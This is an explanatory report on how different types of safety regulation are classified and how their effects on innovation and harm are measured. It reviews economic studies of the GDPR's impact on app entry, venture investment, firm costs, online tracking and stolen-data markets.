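# Prescriptive and process rules for technology: the evidence on innovation and safety

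## Types of safety rule and how their effects are measured

Safety regulation is the set of binding rules governments use to try to keep useful but risky technologies from hurting people. It covers cars, medical devices, industrial chemicals, food and pipelines, and legislatures have recently extended it to software that handles personal data and to artificial intelligence (AI). A rule can require a specific measure, such as a guard on a saw. It can set a result, such as a stopping distance, and let engineers decide how to meet it. It can also require each firm to study its own dangers, write a safety plan and follow it. Courts add a different kind of pressure by making firms pay for injuries that have already happened.

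People have long disagreed about which of these types of rule works best. Opponents of specific orders warn that they lock in the technology that existed when officials wrote the rule. Opponents of safety plans reply that firms produce paperwork without becoming safer. Both claims can be checked against how many new products reached the market and how many people got hurt after a rule took effect. Researchers have done this for a handful of well-documented laws: Europe's data protection regulation, European and American rules for medical devices, American car standards, chemical bans, and laws that make factories and food plants write safety plans. This research has drawn new interest because lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have had to choose a type of rule for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

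### Means and ends, narrow and whole

The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) provides a useful way to sort rules. The board is part of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. A committee of fourteen wrote the report for the US pipeline regulator, and its members included academics, engineers, an environmentalist and a British safety regulator.

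The committee classified rules by whether they require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they address one narrow contributor to a harm or the harm as a whole. These two distinctions give four types of rule. US car standards for lighting, braking and occupant protection are narrow, since each addresses a single contributor to road deaths. The fuel economy rules address their problem as a whole, since a carmaker must reach an average across its entire fleet and may do so by changing weight, engines or the mix of models it sells.

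A prescriptive rule is a narrow rule about means that orders or forbids a specific measure, design or substance. For example, a rule may require employers to put up a hazard sign in set colours. An inspector can check the sign quickly, but the employer has to keep it even after somebody invents a better warning.

A performance standard is usually narrow too, but it sets a result to be met in a test or in use and leaves the method to the firm. For example, some building codes require that everyone inside can get out within a given time, and let the architect choose between wider stairs, more doors or a different floor plan.

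A process rule makes a firm assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Scholars often call this management-based regulation. American meat plants work under one. Each plant must chart every stage of its processing, find the points where it can stop contamination, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits and record what it does when one is exceeded. Although a process rule is flexible, on the grid it is a rule about means that covers the whole risk, because it requires the firm to plan but sets no target for how many customers may fall ill.

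Liability is a firm's duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm after it happens. The committee grouped it with rules that target ends and the whole problem, such as an employer's broad duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. Wet-floor signs are a familiar result of liability, since employers would rather buy a sign than face a lawsuit. Liability's weakness is that a firm may give little weight to a remote lawsuit, or may lack the money to pay for a catastrophe.

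The types overlap. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one exhaust limit for engines by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most manufacturers could meet it only with a catalytic converter. The limit was formally a performance standard and left room for later inventions, but at the time it constrained those manufacturers as tightly as a requirement to fit the device. Premarket approval, which requires a regulator to accept a product before anyone may sell it, is not a separate type. The committee treated permits and licences as ways of enforcing a rule, and a government can attach them to rules of any type.

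The committee spent much of its effort on vocabulary because officials and industry representatives used "performance-based" for two different kinds of rule. Some meant rules that set a result. Others, including the pipeline regulator that had commissioned the study, meant rules that require a management system and let the firm shape it. The confusion probably arose because both kinds allow flexibility, but a management-system rule does not require a pipeline operator to keep its failures below any particular number. Many of the committee's own members had started out believing that such rules did demand safety results. The meaning of "prescriptive" also varied, and some people who briefed the committee applied it to performance standards that only one technology could meet. A claim that performance-based regulation reduces accidents may therefore concern either a performance standard or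 a process rule, and readers have to look up the rule to find out which.

In *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the National Academies report, the committee called claims about the merits of each type "too often anecdotal" and judged that systematic research on which works better was lacking. This is partly because major disasters are so rare that neither years without one nor a single disaster is strong evidence about the quality of the rules. Before April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and eleven workers died, many observers thought the American rules for offshore drilling were working well. The committee's verdict, now eight years old, applies most strongly to catastrophes. Researchers can count common harms, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite one study that links process rules to less toxic air pollution and another that links them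 to fewer foodborne illnesses.

### When a process rule should do better

The theory here is more developed than the evidence. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) worked out the conditions under which a process rule should work better than the other types. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. Process rules intervene at the planning stage, prescriptive rules at the acting stage, and performance standards at the output stage.

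Their main assumption is that a firm generally knows better than the government how to reduce the harm it causes, but has little motive to spend money on the problem or to share what it knows. This matters because research, monitoring and enforcement are expensive. If they cost nothing, officials could write a perfect technical order for every plant and revise it whenever the technology changed. The best choice of rule therefore depends on what a government can find out cheaply.

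A performance standard is workable where officials can measure the result at low cost, and it will generally cost firms less than a prescriptive rule because each firm picks its own method. A prescriptive rule is workable where firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one good method suits nearly all of them. The case for a process rule is strongest where neither condition holds. Food comes close to this, because an inspector who looks at and smells a carcass will miss most microbes, and processing methods vary and keep changing.

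Coglianese and Lazer argue that compulsory planning can change what firms do, even though firms could already plan voluntarily, because looking for improvements costs money. A change in procedure might both cut waste and prevent accidents, but a manager will not look for it if the search costs more than the firm expects to gain. Once the law forces the firm to pay for the search anyway, the firm may well act on what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer describe these gains as potential. Some improvements will benefit the public but cost the firm money, and a firm can include those in its plan without carrying them out. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but does not require them to carry out the plans.

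By the same argument, a firm that must install a named technology should have little reason to search for a better one, while performance standards and process rules leave firms free to search. Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI, where systems differ greatly, change quickly and have countless uses. They conclude that AI regulation should rely mainly on process rules, with prescriptive rules for the few hazards that officials understand well.

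Process rules make most sense where results are hard to measure, which is also where researchers will have the most difficulty showing that the rules did any good. We should therefore expect little proof of their benefits whether or not they work.

### Where the laws fall

The table shows where each law mainly falls on the grid. The entry for car standards follows the Transportation Research Board, and the entry for the EU's AI Act follows Coglianese and Crum. The other entries come from applying the committee's two questions to each law's central duties.

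| Law | Place on the grid |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (EU) | Means, narrow and whole: limits on data use plus risk assessment |
| Medical device law (US) | Ends: evidence about the device before sale |
| Medical device law (EU) | Ends and means: evidence about the device plus an audited quality system |
| Car safety standards (US) | Ends, narrow: performance standards |
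| Automatic braking standard (US) | Ends, narrow: braking tests |
| Mirror standard (US) | Means, narrow: compulsory mirrors |
| Chemical bans | Means, narrow: forbidden substances |
| REACH, the chemical registration law (EU) | Means, whole: firms assess their own chemicals, with bans in reserve |
| Food, chemical-plant and toxics planning laws (US) | Means, whole: process rules |
| AI Act (EU) | Means, narrow and whole: banned uses plus risk management |
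| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | Means, whole: safety plans for frontier AI |

Very few of these laws are purely prescriptive. The chemical bans are, and the mirror standard nearly is, which makes it an exception in car law, since regulators have long read that law as allowing only performance standards. The GDPR, which critics often cite as the model of heavy-handed regulation, contains many process rules. Regulators in older industries also commonly mix types of rule. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a talk on the committee's report, noted that regulators in all of the report's pipeline and offshore case studies used every type. Norway's and Britain's North Sea rules were about as dense as the American ones, although both countries have a reputation for relying on safety plans.

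This limits what any study of these laws can establish about rule types. A clean test would compare similar firms with the same hazard, some under a prescriptive rule and others under a process rule. Researchers nearly always have to compare a whole package of duties with no law, or with the previous law. Even if the GDPR as a whole caused a drop in new apps, for example, researchers would need further evidence to attribute the drop to its consent rules rather than its risk assessments. Comparing industries does not solve the problem, because regulators tend to choose process rules for messy hazards and prescriptive rules for well-understood ones. A difference in injuries between two industries may therefore only reflect a difference in their hazards.

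### What counts as innovation and as harm

Researchers cannot observe innovation directly, so they use indirect measures. Patents record only the inventions that a firm thought worth protecting, and some industries patent far more readily than others. Counts of new products, such as apps in a store or devices on the market, are closer to what customers get, but they give a trivial product the same weight as a breakthrough. Researchers also track the entry of new firms, because compliance costs may burden small newcomers most. Investment, often venture capital, reflects what financiers expect and can change within months of a new rule, long before any product appears. These measures can move in different directions. For example, a law might lead established firms to patent more while keeping new firms out.

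Realized harm means actual deaths, injuries, thefts or exposures to a dangerous substance. Data on predicted risk and compliance are much easier to collect, but they can mislead. The Transportation Research Board describes research on American risk-management plans for hazardous chemicals in which some smaller firms moved stock off-site to stay below the legal threshold. This technically put the firms outside the rule, but some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage. Test results can also mislead. A package can pass a child-resistance test and still be too hard to open for the adults who need the medicine.

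Counts of realized harm can mislead after a new law takes effect. The law often requires firms to report incidents they used to keep quiet, so the recorded number rises even if nothing has become more dangerous.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Suppose a safety rule covers one group of factories but not a similar group, called the control group. Each group has 50 injuries in the year before the rule. In the year after, the regulated factories have 30 and the control group has 40. Injuries fell by 20 in the regulated factories, but they also fell by 10 in the control group, perhaps because machines improved everywhere. The effect of the rule is the difference, 10 fewer injuries.

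This is difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in an unregulated group from the change in a regulated one:

(30 − 50) − (40 − 50) = −20 − (−10) = −10

Researchers use the control group to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule and so cannot be observed. In the example, the counterfactual is 40 injuries in the regulated factories.

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, illustrate the method with Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014 and others did not. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose from 322.7 to 326.5 in the states that expanded it. A before-and-after comparison of those states alone would suggest that the expansion increased deaths. In the other states the rate rose further,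 from 376.4 to 382.7, so the estimated effect is 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000. The method allows for the two groups' very different starting levels because it compares only the changes.

Those figures weight each county by its population, so they describe the average adult. If every county counts equally, the result describes the average county, and the effect disappears (an increase of 0.1). Both calculations are correct. Baker and colleagues offer the numbers as a teaching example, not as the best estimate of Medicaid's effect.

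This method depends on the assumption that, without the rule, the regulated group would have changed by as much as the control group did, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers cannot test this directly because they cannot observe what would have happened without the rule. They look for indirect support, for instance by checking whether the groups were similar and changed by similar amounts in earlier years. In the factory example, if the regulated plants had already been improving faster and would have reached 33 injuries on their own, the rule prevented 3 injuries, not 10.

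This method can misestimate a safety rule's effect in two other ways. Firms often know about a rule years before it comes into force and may change their products early, so the "before" figure already includes some of the effect. A rule can also affect the control group, for example when a company that sells worldwide redesigns all its products to satisfy one jurisdiction. If the control factories fell to 40 partly because they copied the regulated ones, and would otherwise have been at 45, the true effect is 15 and the calculation understates it. The same arithmetic applies to innovation, with new products or patents counted instead of injuries.

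### Dividing by use

Exposure is how much a product is used. Dividing the number of harms by exposure gives the rate of harm. If a device causes 10 injuries in 100 uses one year and 15 injuries in 300 uses the next, the number of injuries has risen by 50 percent, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per 100 uses, so each use is half as risky.

The injury count can also fall while the rate rises, which matters for rules that keep products off the market. If injuries fall from 10 to 5 while uses fall from 100 to 40, the count halves but the rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per 100 uses. Injuries fell because people used the product less, and some of those who went without it may have come to harm as a result. Neither measure is always the right one, since the rate shows how dangerous each use is and the count shows how much harm the product does in total. A study that has only counts cannot show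 whether a product became safer or was just used less.

Whether a rule appears to work can depend on whether researchers compare absolute or percentage changes. If harms fall from 50 to 40 in a control group and from 100 to 80 in a regulated group, the regulated group has 10 more fewer harms than the control group's fall would predict, so the rule appears to work. In percentage terms, harms fall by 20% in both groups and the rule appears to have no effect. Baker and colleagues warn that parallel trends may hold for one way of measuring an outcome and fail for another, so researchers need a reason for their choice that does not depend on the result.

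## The GDPR: new apps, investment and firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It covers all information relating to an identifiable person, including online identifiers such as IP addresses, and binds firms anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU. Nearly every firm holds some personal data, and regulators have fined restaurants and manufacturers as well as technology companies. Economists have measured the law's effects on new products, investment, costs and profits, and most have concluded that it hurt firms.

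### What the law forbids and what it makes firms do

The GDPR has 99 articles, which Johnson (2023) sorts for economists in *Economic research on privacy regulation*. Some are prescriptive. Firms may use personal data only if they have one of six legal grounds. The three that matter most to businesses are the person's consent, the need to fulfil a contract, and a "legitimate interest" that does not override the person's privacy. Consent must be a deliberate act, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Firms face tighter limits on data about health, religion or sexual orientation, and they may send data out of Europe only to countries with adequate protection or under special arrangements. People can also demand to see, correct, move or delete their data.

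Other articles are process rules. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones. Firms must keep records of what they do with personal data and assess the impact of risky uses in advance, and many must appoint a data protection officer. Firms must also take "appropriate" security measures. The law does not specify which measures, but it requires firms to weigh the risks, the state of the art and the cost.

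National regulators enforce these rules with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. But most of the 1,279 fines that one public database had listed by September 2022 were for €10,000 or less.

### The lost apps

The most striking claim about the GDPR and innovation comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store, the main app store for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. The researchers had no complete catalogue, so they searched for the apps they knew, added the "similar apps" that Google suggested, and repeated this until only new apps turned up. They then checked the whole list every quarter.

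The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and 32 percent fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when enforcement began.

Entry was harder to measure because the researchers often discovered an app several quarters after its launch, so the newest apps would always have looked scarce. They therefore compared apps over equal periods, for example by counting only those found within two quarters of launch. On this basis, entry was 47 percent lower after the GDPR took effect than before.

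Janßen and colleagues looked for a control group but did not find one. Among apps whose developers lived in the EU, 42 percent left the store in the year after the GDPR took effect. In six distant countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 38 to 50 percent. They concluded that the law had affected developers everywhere, but the figures would look the same if something else had removed apps everywhere.

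Their case therefore rests on timing and on which apps left. Among apps that asked for access to private data, such as a phone's location or contacts, 30 percent left within a quarter, compared with 16 percent of other apps. The apps that left had also received fewer updates beforehand, which suggests that their developers did not think them worth the cost of compliance.

More direct evidence comes from the team's October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law clearly stopped some products, but the survey cannot confirm the size of the fall in apps in the store because it counted developers rather than apps and missed those who had stopped developing apps altogether.

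### Why lost entry can be expensive

Users lost little when apps left around May 2018, because those apps had only about 3 percent of the market. Janßen and colleagues argue that the harm came from the apps that developers never launched. Their argument depends on whether anyone can predict which apps will succeed.

Suppose developers would launch 100 apps without the law, and 20 of them would reach 10,000 installations. The law makes each app more expensive to build and less profitable to run, so developers launch only 53. The loss to users depends on which 47 are missing. If developers could predict success perfectly, they would drop 47 apps that would have failed, and users would still get all 20 successes. If developers could not predict success at all, the missing 47 would be a random draw that included about 9 successes, and users would get about 11.

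Counting successful apps can show which case is closer to the truth. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Use of each quarter's new apps, estimated from the number of user ratings, fell by 45 percent relative to the number of Android users. Developers seem to have had little idea which apps would do well, so the law prevented successful apps nearly as often as unsuccessful ones.

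Losing almost half of all new apps reduces the value of the store by less than half, because a user who misses one app can often install a similar one. The researchers therefore estimated a model of demand with a parameter, σ, for how easily apps replace one another. They estimated σ at 0.36, where 1 means that apps are perfect substitutes. They then simulated deleting 47.2 percent of apps at random from the pre-GDPR store and calculated the change in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. On average over 500 such deletions, it fell by 32 percent. This is a forecast for the time when developers have replaced every pre-GDPR app at the new, lower rate, not a loss observed in 2018 or 2019.

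The forecast is sensitive to its assumptions. If σ were 0.75, the loss would be about 13 percent. The forecast also deletes apps at random, which assumes that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. But the number of successful apps fell slightly less than entry did, which suggests that developers have some foresight. When the team allowed for just enough foresight to reproduce those figures (a correlation of 0.12 between an app's predicted and actual quality), the estimated loss fell to 17.5 percent. This estimate is at least as well supported as the more widely quoted loss of a third.

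Janßen and colleagues also compared the loss of consumer surplus with the gain in privacy. They put the loss at about $29 per user per year, although they had little confidence in the dollar value. With the smaller estimate it would be about $16. After the GDPR, apps asked for slightly fewer kinds of private data. Earlier studies of what people would pay to avoid such requests imply that the reduction was worth between $1 and $11 a year.

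That range leaves out everything else the law gives people. In a survey of Polish students that Johnson describes, Sobolewski and Paliński asked what four of the GDPR's data rights were worth, and the answers added up to €6.50 per person per month, or €78 a year. But Janßen and colleagues found no sign that users preferred less intrusive apps. Any judgement of the law's costs and benefits therefore depends heavily on whether one values privacy by what people say or by which apps they install.

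### Google's purge and Apple's store

Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), disputed the finding in the month the paper appeared. They argued in *Response* that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google had announced in 2017 that it would remove apps that broke its privacy rules, and it had improved the software that screened apps. In December 2017 it said that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android. Its store had been open for ten years, and abandoned apps and copies of popular ones had piled up.

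The timing gives them some support. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018 and about half a million more by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady for nearly a month and began to fall again six days before enforcement of the GDPR. The law also applied to Apple's store, but the number of apps there did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018. Over the following quarters it fell by about a tenth, much as it had before the law.

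Kollnig and Binns have the stronger explanation of why apps left the store. The signs that Janßen and colleagues attributed to the GDPR fit a purge by Google equally well, since Google would also have removed intrusive apps and apps that nobody updated, wherever the developer lived. Janßen and colleagues ruled out Google's privacy policies because they were announced more than a year before or after the GDPR took effect, but the announcement dates do not show when Google removed apps. The Android version rule is a weak part of Kollnig and Binns's explanation, because the articles they cite describe it as a requirement for new and updated apps from late 2018, which would not have removed old apps in spring 2018.

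Kollnig and Binns's reply does less damage to the finding on new apps. They suggest that stricter screening and changes to Google's search reduced the number of new apps, and that the search changes could also have hidden new apps from researchers who relied on Google's suggestions. But AppBrain, a separate tracking service, also recorded a fall in new apps on Google's store, from about 200,000 a quarter to about 100,000. Google's changes also cannot explain the fall in Apple's store, where Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps had halved by late 2018.

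Joel Waldfogel, one of the paper's four authors, defended it in the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (June 2022). He accepted that Google had done some cleaning up of its store, said the apps that left were unimportant because few people used them, and cited Apple's store as evidence that Google did not cause the fall in new apps.

The Apple data still do not show that the GDPR caused the fall. Entry began to drop on both stores after the middle of 2017, almost a year before enforcement. Janßen and colleagues' theory predicts this early drop, because an app earns money over several years and developers knew the law was coming. But a market filling up after years of growth would also have produced an early fall on both stores. The question remains unsettled in the study, which co-author Kesler lists as a working paper dated 2023.

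### The missing control group

Johnson explains why this problem recurs throughout research on the GDPR. The law took effect on the same day in 31 countries, the 28 then in the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so researchers cannot compare early adopters with late ones. Any other shock that hit only Europe after May 2018 would look like an effect of the law. American firms are an imperfect control group because many firms outside these countries also had to comply if they had European customers, and some extended their new practices to everyone because a single system was cheaper.

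Compliance was also uneven. In one survey, most firms admitted that they had not complied by the deadline, and the European Commission acknowledged in 2019 that weak enforcement had limited the law's effectiveness. Researchers therefore measure the effects of the GDPR as firms applied it, which may differ from what the text requires.

The law also changed the data that researchers use. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver studied websites that measure their traffic with Adobe software, and found that recorded visits and sales fell by about 12 percent after the GDPR. Some of the missing visitors had only refused to let the site record them, so the researchers could establish only that the real fall was at least about 0.5 percent.

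Economists have partly worked around these problems. Some compare industries by how much they sell to Europe, and others compare a website with itself a year earlier. Several use differences in how strict national regulators are. In a 2008 survey, firms in Germany and Sweden rated their data regulators the strictest in the EU, and firms in Bulgaria and Greece rated theirs the laxest. The GDPR's effects were larger in the countries with strict regulators, even after researchers adjusted for national income. A slowdown unrelated to privacy would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

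### Investment in new firms

Jia, Jin and Wagman used difference-in-differences to compare venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of them, in the EU and the United States. After enforcement began, the number of deals for technology firms in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States. The drop was largest for early-stage firms, data-dependent firms, firms that sell to consumers, and firms in health care and finance. The GDPR is a plausible cause because privacy law should affect most of these firms more than others.

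The size of the effect is less certain, because investors can move money between Europe and the United States. Suppose European deals fell from 100 to 82 and some of the money moved to the United States, raising American deals from 100 to 111. The comparison would show a 26 percent fall, although Europe had lost only 18 percent. There is some reason to suspect this, because foreign investors cut back in Europe more than local ones did. The comparison could also understate the fall. Kircher and Foerderer found that venture deals for American app companies also fell slightly after the GDPR, relative to American firms that sell software to businesses.

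Koutroumpis and colleagues compared industries within the UK, ranking them by how much attention they received from the country's data regulator. In the more closely watched industries, the entry of new firms fell by 12 percent relative to the others, and exits rose by 13 percent. The regulator did not choose its targets at random, so this is not a clean experiment either, but it supports the view that the law discouraged newcomers. The effect is much smaller than the halving of new apps.

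### Data, costs and profits

The best evidence on established firms comes from cloud computing. Demirer and colleagues used a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that used data centres only in Europe with firms that used them only in the United States. They studied about 37,000 firms and adjusted for differences in industry and earlier usage. Before the GDPR, usage in the two groups had followed similar trends. By the second year after enforcement began, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing than they would have if they had kept pace with the American firms.

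Firms could have moved their data to their own machines or to a rival provider, which would have produced the same numbers. The team found similar results among firms that used only one cloud provider and among start-ups, which rarely own much equipment, so this is probably not the main explanation. The GDPR was also partly meant to reduce storage, since it requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. The records do not show whether the missing data were personal or useful to the firms.

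Demirer and colleagues estimated the cost by modelling how firms combine data with computing. They found that the two are strong complements, so a firm with less data cannot easily make up for it by computing more. European firms behaved as if the cost of storing data had risen by 22 percent (20 percent in an earlier version of the study). The increase was 28 percent in software and 15 percent in manufacturing, and larger for small firms than for big ones.

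Total costs rose far less, because storage is a small part of most firms' spending. In their February 2026 revision, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised variable production costs by 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing, or about €18 billion a year in total. This figure excludes multinational firms, the effect on innovation, and fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary.

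A small rise in costs can reduce profits noticeably. A software firm with sales of 100 and costs of 90 makes a profit of 10. If its costs rise by 0.6 percent and it cannot raise prices, its profit falls to 9.46, a drop of more than 5 percent.

Studies of company accounts reached similar conclusions. Chen, Frey and Presidente examined almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries. To avoid needing a country unaffected by the GDPR, they compared industries by the share of output sold to the EU. The larger that share, the more firms' profits and sales fell. Koski and Valmari compared about 267,000 European and American firms and found no significant effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9 percent reduction in data-intensive sectors such as banking and telecommunications. Their data end in 2018, so they cover only the first seven months of enforcement.

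### Larger suppliers and smaller rivals

Several of these studies found that small firms suffered more than large ones. One reason is that some compliance costs hardly vary with firm size, so large firms can spread them over more sales. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg identified another in the market for web technology vendors, which supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. When enforcement began, websites cut the number of vendors they shared data with. They tended to drop small vendors, so the market became more concentrated. Peukert and colleagues found the same with different data.

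Within a few months, websites were using as many vendors as before the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg had no data on the earlier trend, and the industry was growing anyway, so they treat only the immediate change as an effect of the law. Their strongest evidence is that vendor numbers fell and concentration rose again when the French regulator set websites a deadline in April 2021, and also when the industry changed its own consent system, which a coincidence in May 2018 could not explain.

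### What kind of innovation, and which duties

The GDPR appears to have reduced some kinds of innovation and encouraged others. Chen, Frey and Presidente found that patents by firms in information technology services rose by about 30 percent, although that estimate is imprecise. Martin and colleagues interviewed start-ups and lawyers in 2018, and the interviews suggested that the GDPR created demand for encryption and compliance software, while some founders abandoned products. In an annual survey of German firms, Blind and colleagues found that 35 percent said data protection rules hampered their innovation and 5 percent said the rules helped. They also found a shift from radical to incremental innovations.

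The prohibitions and the process duties took effect on the same day, so the best hint about which caused the harm comes from the survey of German app developers. When asked about the difficulties of complying, 85 percent mentioned administrative burdens, and developers particularly cited the cost of legal advice and data protection officers. Among developers who earned money from advertising, 38 percent said their revenue had fallen, which is more likely to reflect the limits on using people's data without consent than the process duties. Both parts of the law appear to have hurt app developers, and the process duties also burdened those who did not depend on personal data for their income.

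## The GDPR: tracking, data theft and breaches

Whether the GDPR justified its costs depends on how much it helped the people whose data it protects. Its drafters wanted firms to collect less data about people without their agreement, and to lose less data to theft and careless mistakes. Researchers have measured collection by counting trackers, and losses by counting breaches and stolen records.

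### Trackers on websites

A web page usually loads advertisements, visitor statistics tools or social media buttons from companies other than the site's owner, and many of these companies also record who is viewing the page. A company with trackers on thousands of sites can build a detailed profile of a person's habits. Under both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on cookies and similar technology, a site generally needs visitors' consent before it lets these companies track them.

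Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with a control group. Tracking increased in both groups, but less on the regulated sites. They estimate that the law reduced the number of trackers by about four per site, or 15 percent. Most of the effect was on trackers that collect and share personal data. The law had little effect on advertising trackers, the most common kind.

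This may be an underestimate, because publishers outside the EU must also follow the GDPR when Europeans visit them, so the law partly covered the control group. Enforcement also seems to have mattered. After the French regulator fined Google €50 million in 2019, the number of trackers fell but later rebounded, according to HEC Paris, the business school where Miller teaches.

Another way to estimate the law's effect is to visit the same site from different countries. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded popular websites from servers in ten countries without clicking on anything. On the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, visits from Germany or Spain triggered an average of 4.8 tracker connections, compared with 9.7 for visits from the other eight countries. Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, found a larger gap on 743 sites, where visitors in the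 EU who had not yet answered a consent banner encountered about 80 percent fewer tracking domains.

Much of that protection disappears when the visitor clicks "accept all". In France, doing so raised the average number of tracking domains per site from 9.3 to 33.9. In Ohio, where most trackers load without asking, it raised the number from 48.5 to 56.2. An earlier user study found that 72 percent of people accept everything. If that held in both places, the average visitor would meet about 27 tracking domains per site in France, half as many as the 54 in Ohio. By comparison, switching from Chrome to Brave, a privacy-focused browser, cut tracking domains by only 31 percent in Ohio.

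These comparisons are cleaner than a before-and-after study because each site serves as its own control. But they cannot separate the effect of the GDPR from that of the ePrivacy Directive, or the effect of either law's wording from that of its enforcement. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa also require consent in advance, but their regulators have done little to enforce the requirement, and visitors there encountered more trackers on the global sites than visitors in Germany or Spain did. Yu and colleagues conclude that strong enforcement is the key to more privacy on the web.

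### Trackers in apps

The evidence on mobile apps is less encouraging. For *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig, Binns and colleagues searched the code of nearly two million Android apps from Google's UK store, about half downloaded in 2017 and half in early 2020. The typical app contained addresses belonging to five tracking companies in both years. The share of apps with at least one tracker address rose from 88 to 91 percent. In children's apps, the median fell from six companies to five.

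The study's design could hide an effect of the law in two ways. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group, so they could not tell whether tracking in apps would have grown without the law, as tracking on websites did. Their scan also found addresses in an app's code whether or not the app used them, so it could not detect whether an app had begun to wait for consent before contacting trackers. This second limitation probably explains little, because the same researchers found in a separate study that few apps obtained the consent the law requires.

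Less tracking is only an indirect sign of less harm. The best evidence that it reduces harm comes from Apple, which in 2021 began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, found that complaints about fraud then fell, especially those involving the misuse of personal information. The effect was stronger in areas dominated by firms with risky data practices, and the price of sensitive data on criminal markets rose. It is plausible that the GDPR also prevented some fraud by reducing tracking, but Bian and colleagues did not study the GDPR.

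### Stolen data for sale

The most direct evidence on theft comes from the markets where criminals trade stolen data. SpyCloud, a security company, catalogues packages of this data from Telegram channels and online forums. In *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, Frailey (2024) used 4,394 of these packages, each with a record count and information about the organisation that lost the data or its country. Frailey totalled the packages and records from each country in each quarter from 2017 to 2023, and compared countries under the GDPR with the rest.

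After the GDPR took effect, the number of breaches traded from regulated countries fell by about 60 percent relative to other countries. The fall was 54 percent in the first year and 61 percent after that. The estimate dropped to 48 percent when Frailey excluded data after March 2020, in case the pandemic had distorted the figures. No single EU country accounted for the fall.

Frailey found no statistically significant change in the number of records, but individual packages from regulated organisations grew, and after the first year they held nearly 70 percent more records than they otherwise would have. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Market for Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2026), an updated summary, gives the same fall in breaches and puts the growth in package size at over 60 percent.

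Frailey's central estimate is that the number of records rose by 41 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 40 percent to more than a tripling, so the result doesn't prove that the number stayed the same. A few giant packages dominate the totals. The largest held 716 million records, while the median package held about 47,000.

The growth in package size does not fully offset the fall in breaches either. Suppose criminals had traded 100 packages of 1,000 records each, or 100,000 records. If 40 packages remain and each is 70 percent larger, they hold 68,000 records, about a third fewer. A fall of that size is within Frailey's margin of error. Some alternative models in the paper show a large fall in records, but Frailey distrusts them for good reason. They use logarithms, and most countries had no breaches in most quarters, so the results depend on how the researcher handles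 the zeros.

### Why small targets drop out

Frailey explains the larger packages with a simple model in which a hacker attacks an organisation only if the data are worth more than the cost of getting them. The GDPR lowers the value, because firms store less data, and raises the cost, because firms must secure what they keep.

Suppose a small shop's data are worth 10 to a hacker and cost 8 to steal, and a large retailer's are worth 100 and cost 60. Both are worth attacking. If the law cuts the value of each by a quarter, the shop's data are worth 7.5, which is less than they cost to steal, while the retailer's are worth 75 and remain worth attacking. New security duties also protect small firms more than large ones, because large firms already had more security and the legal minimum changes less for them. The total number of breaches falls, and large organisations make up more of those that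 remain.

Other data fit this account. In a British government survey, organisations with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 95 percent of reported breaches in 2017 and 48 percent in 2022. The share from organisations with at least 250 employees rose from less than 1 percent to about 24 percent. But these are simple before-and-after figures, and hackers may have turned to larger targets for other reasons.

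Ransomware gangs, for example, now often threaten to publish a victim's files, and if the victim pays, the files may never reach the market. Frailey's data cover only what criminals trade, so a rise in such payments would look like a fall in breaches. The GDPR could have encouraged European firms to pay, since a public breach can now bring a fine.

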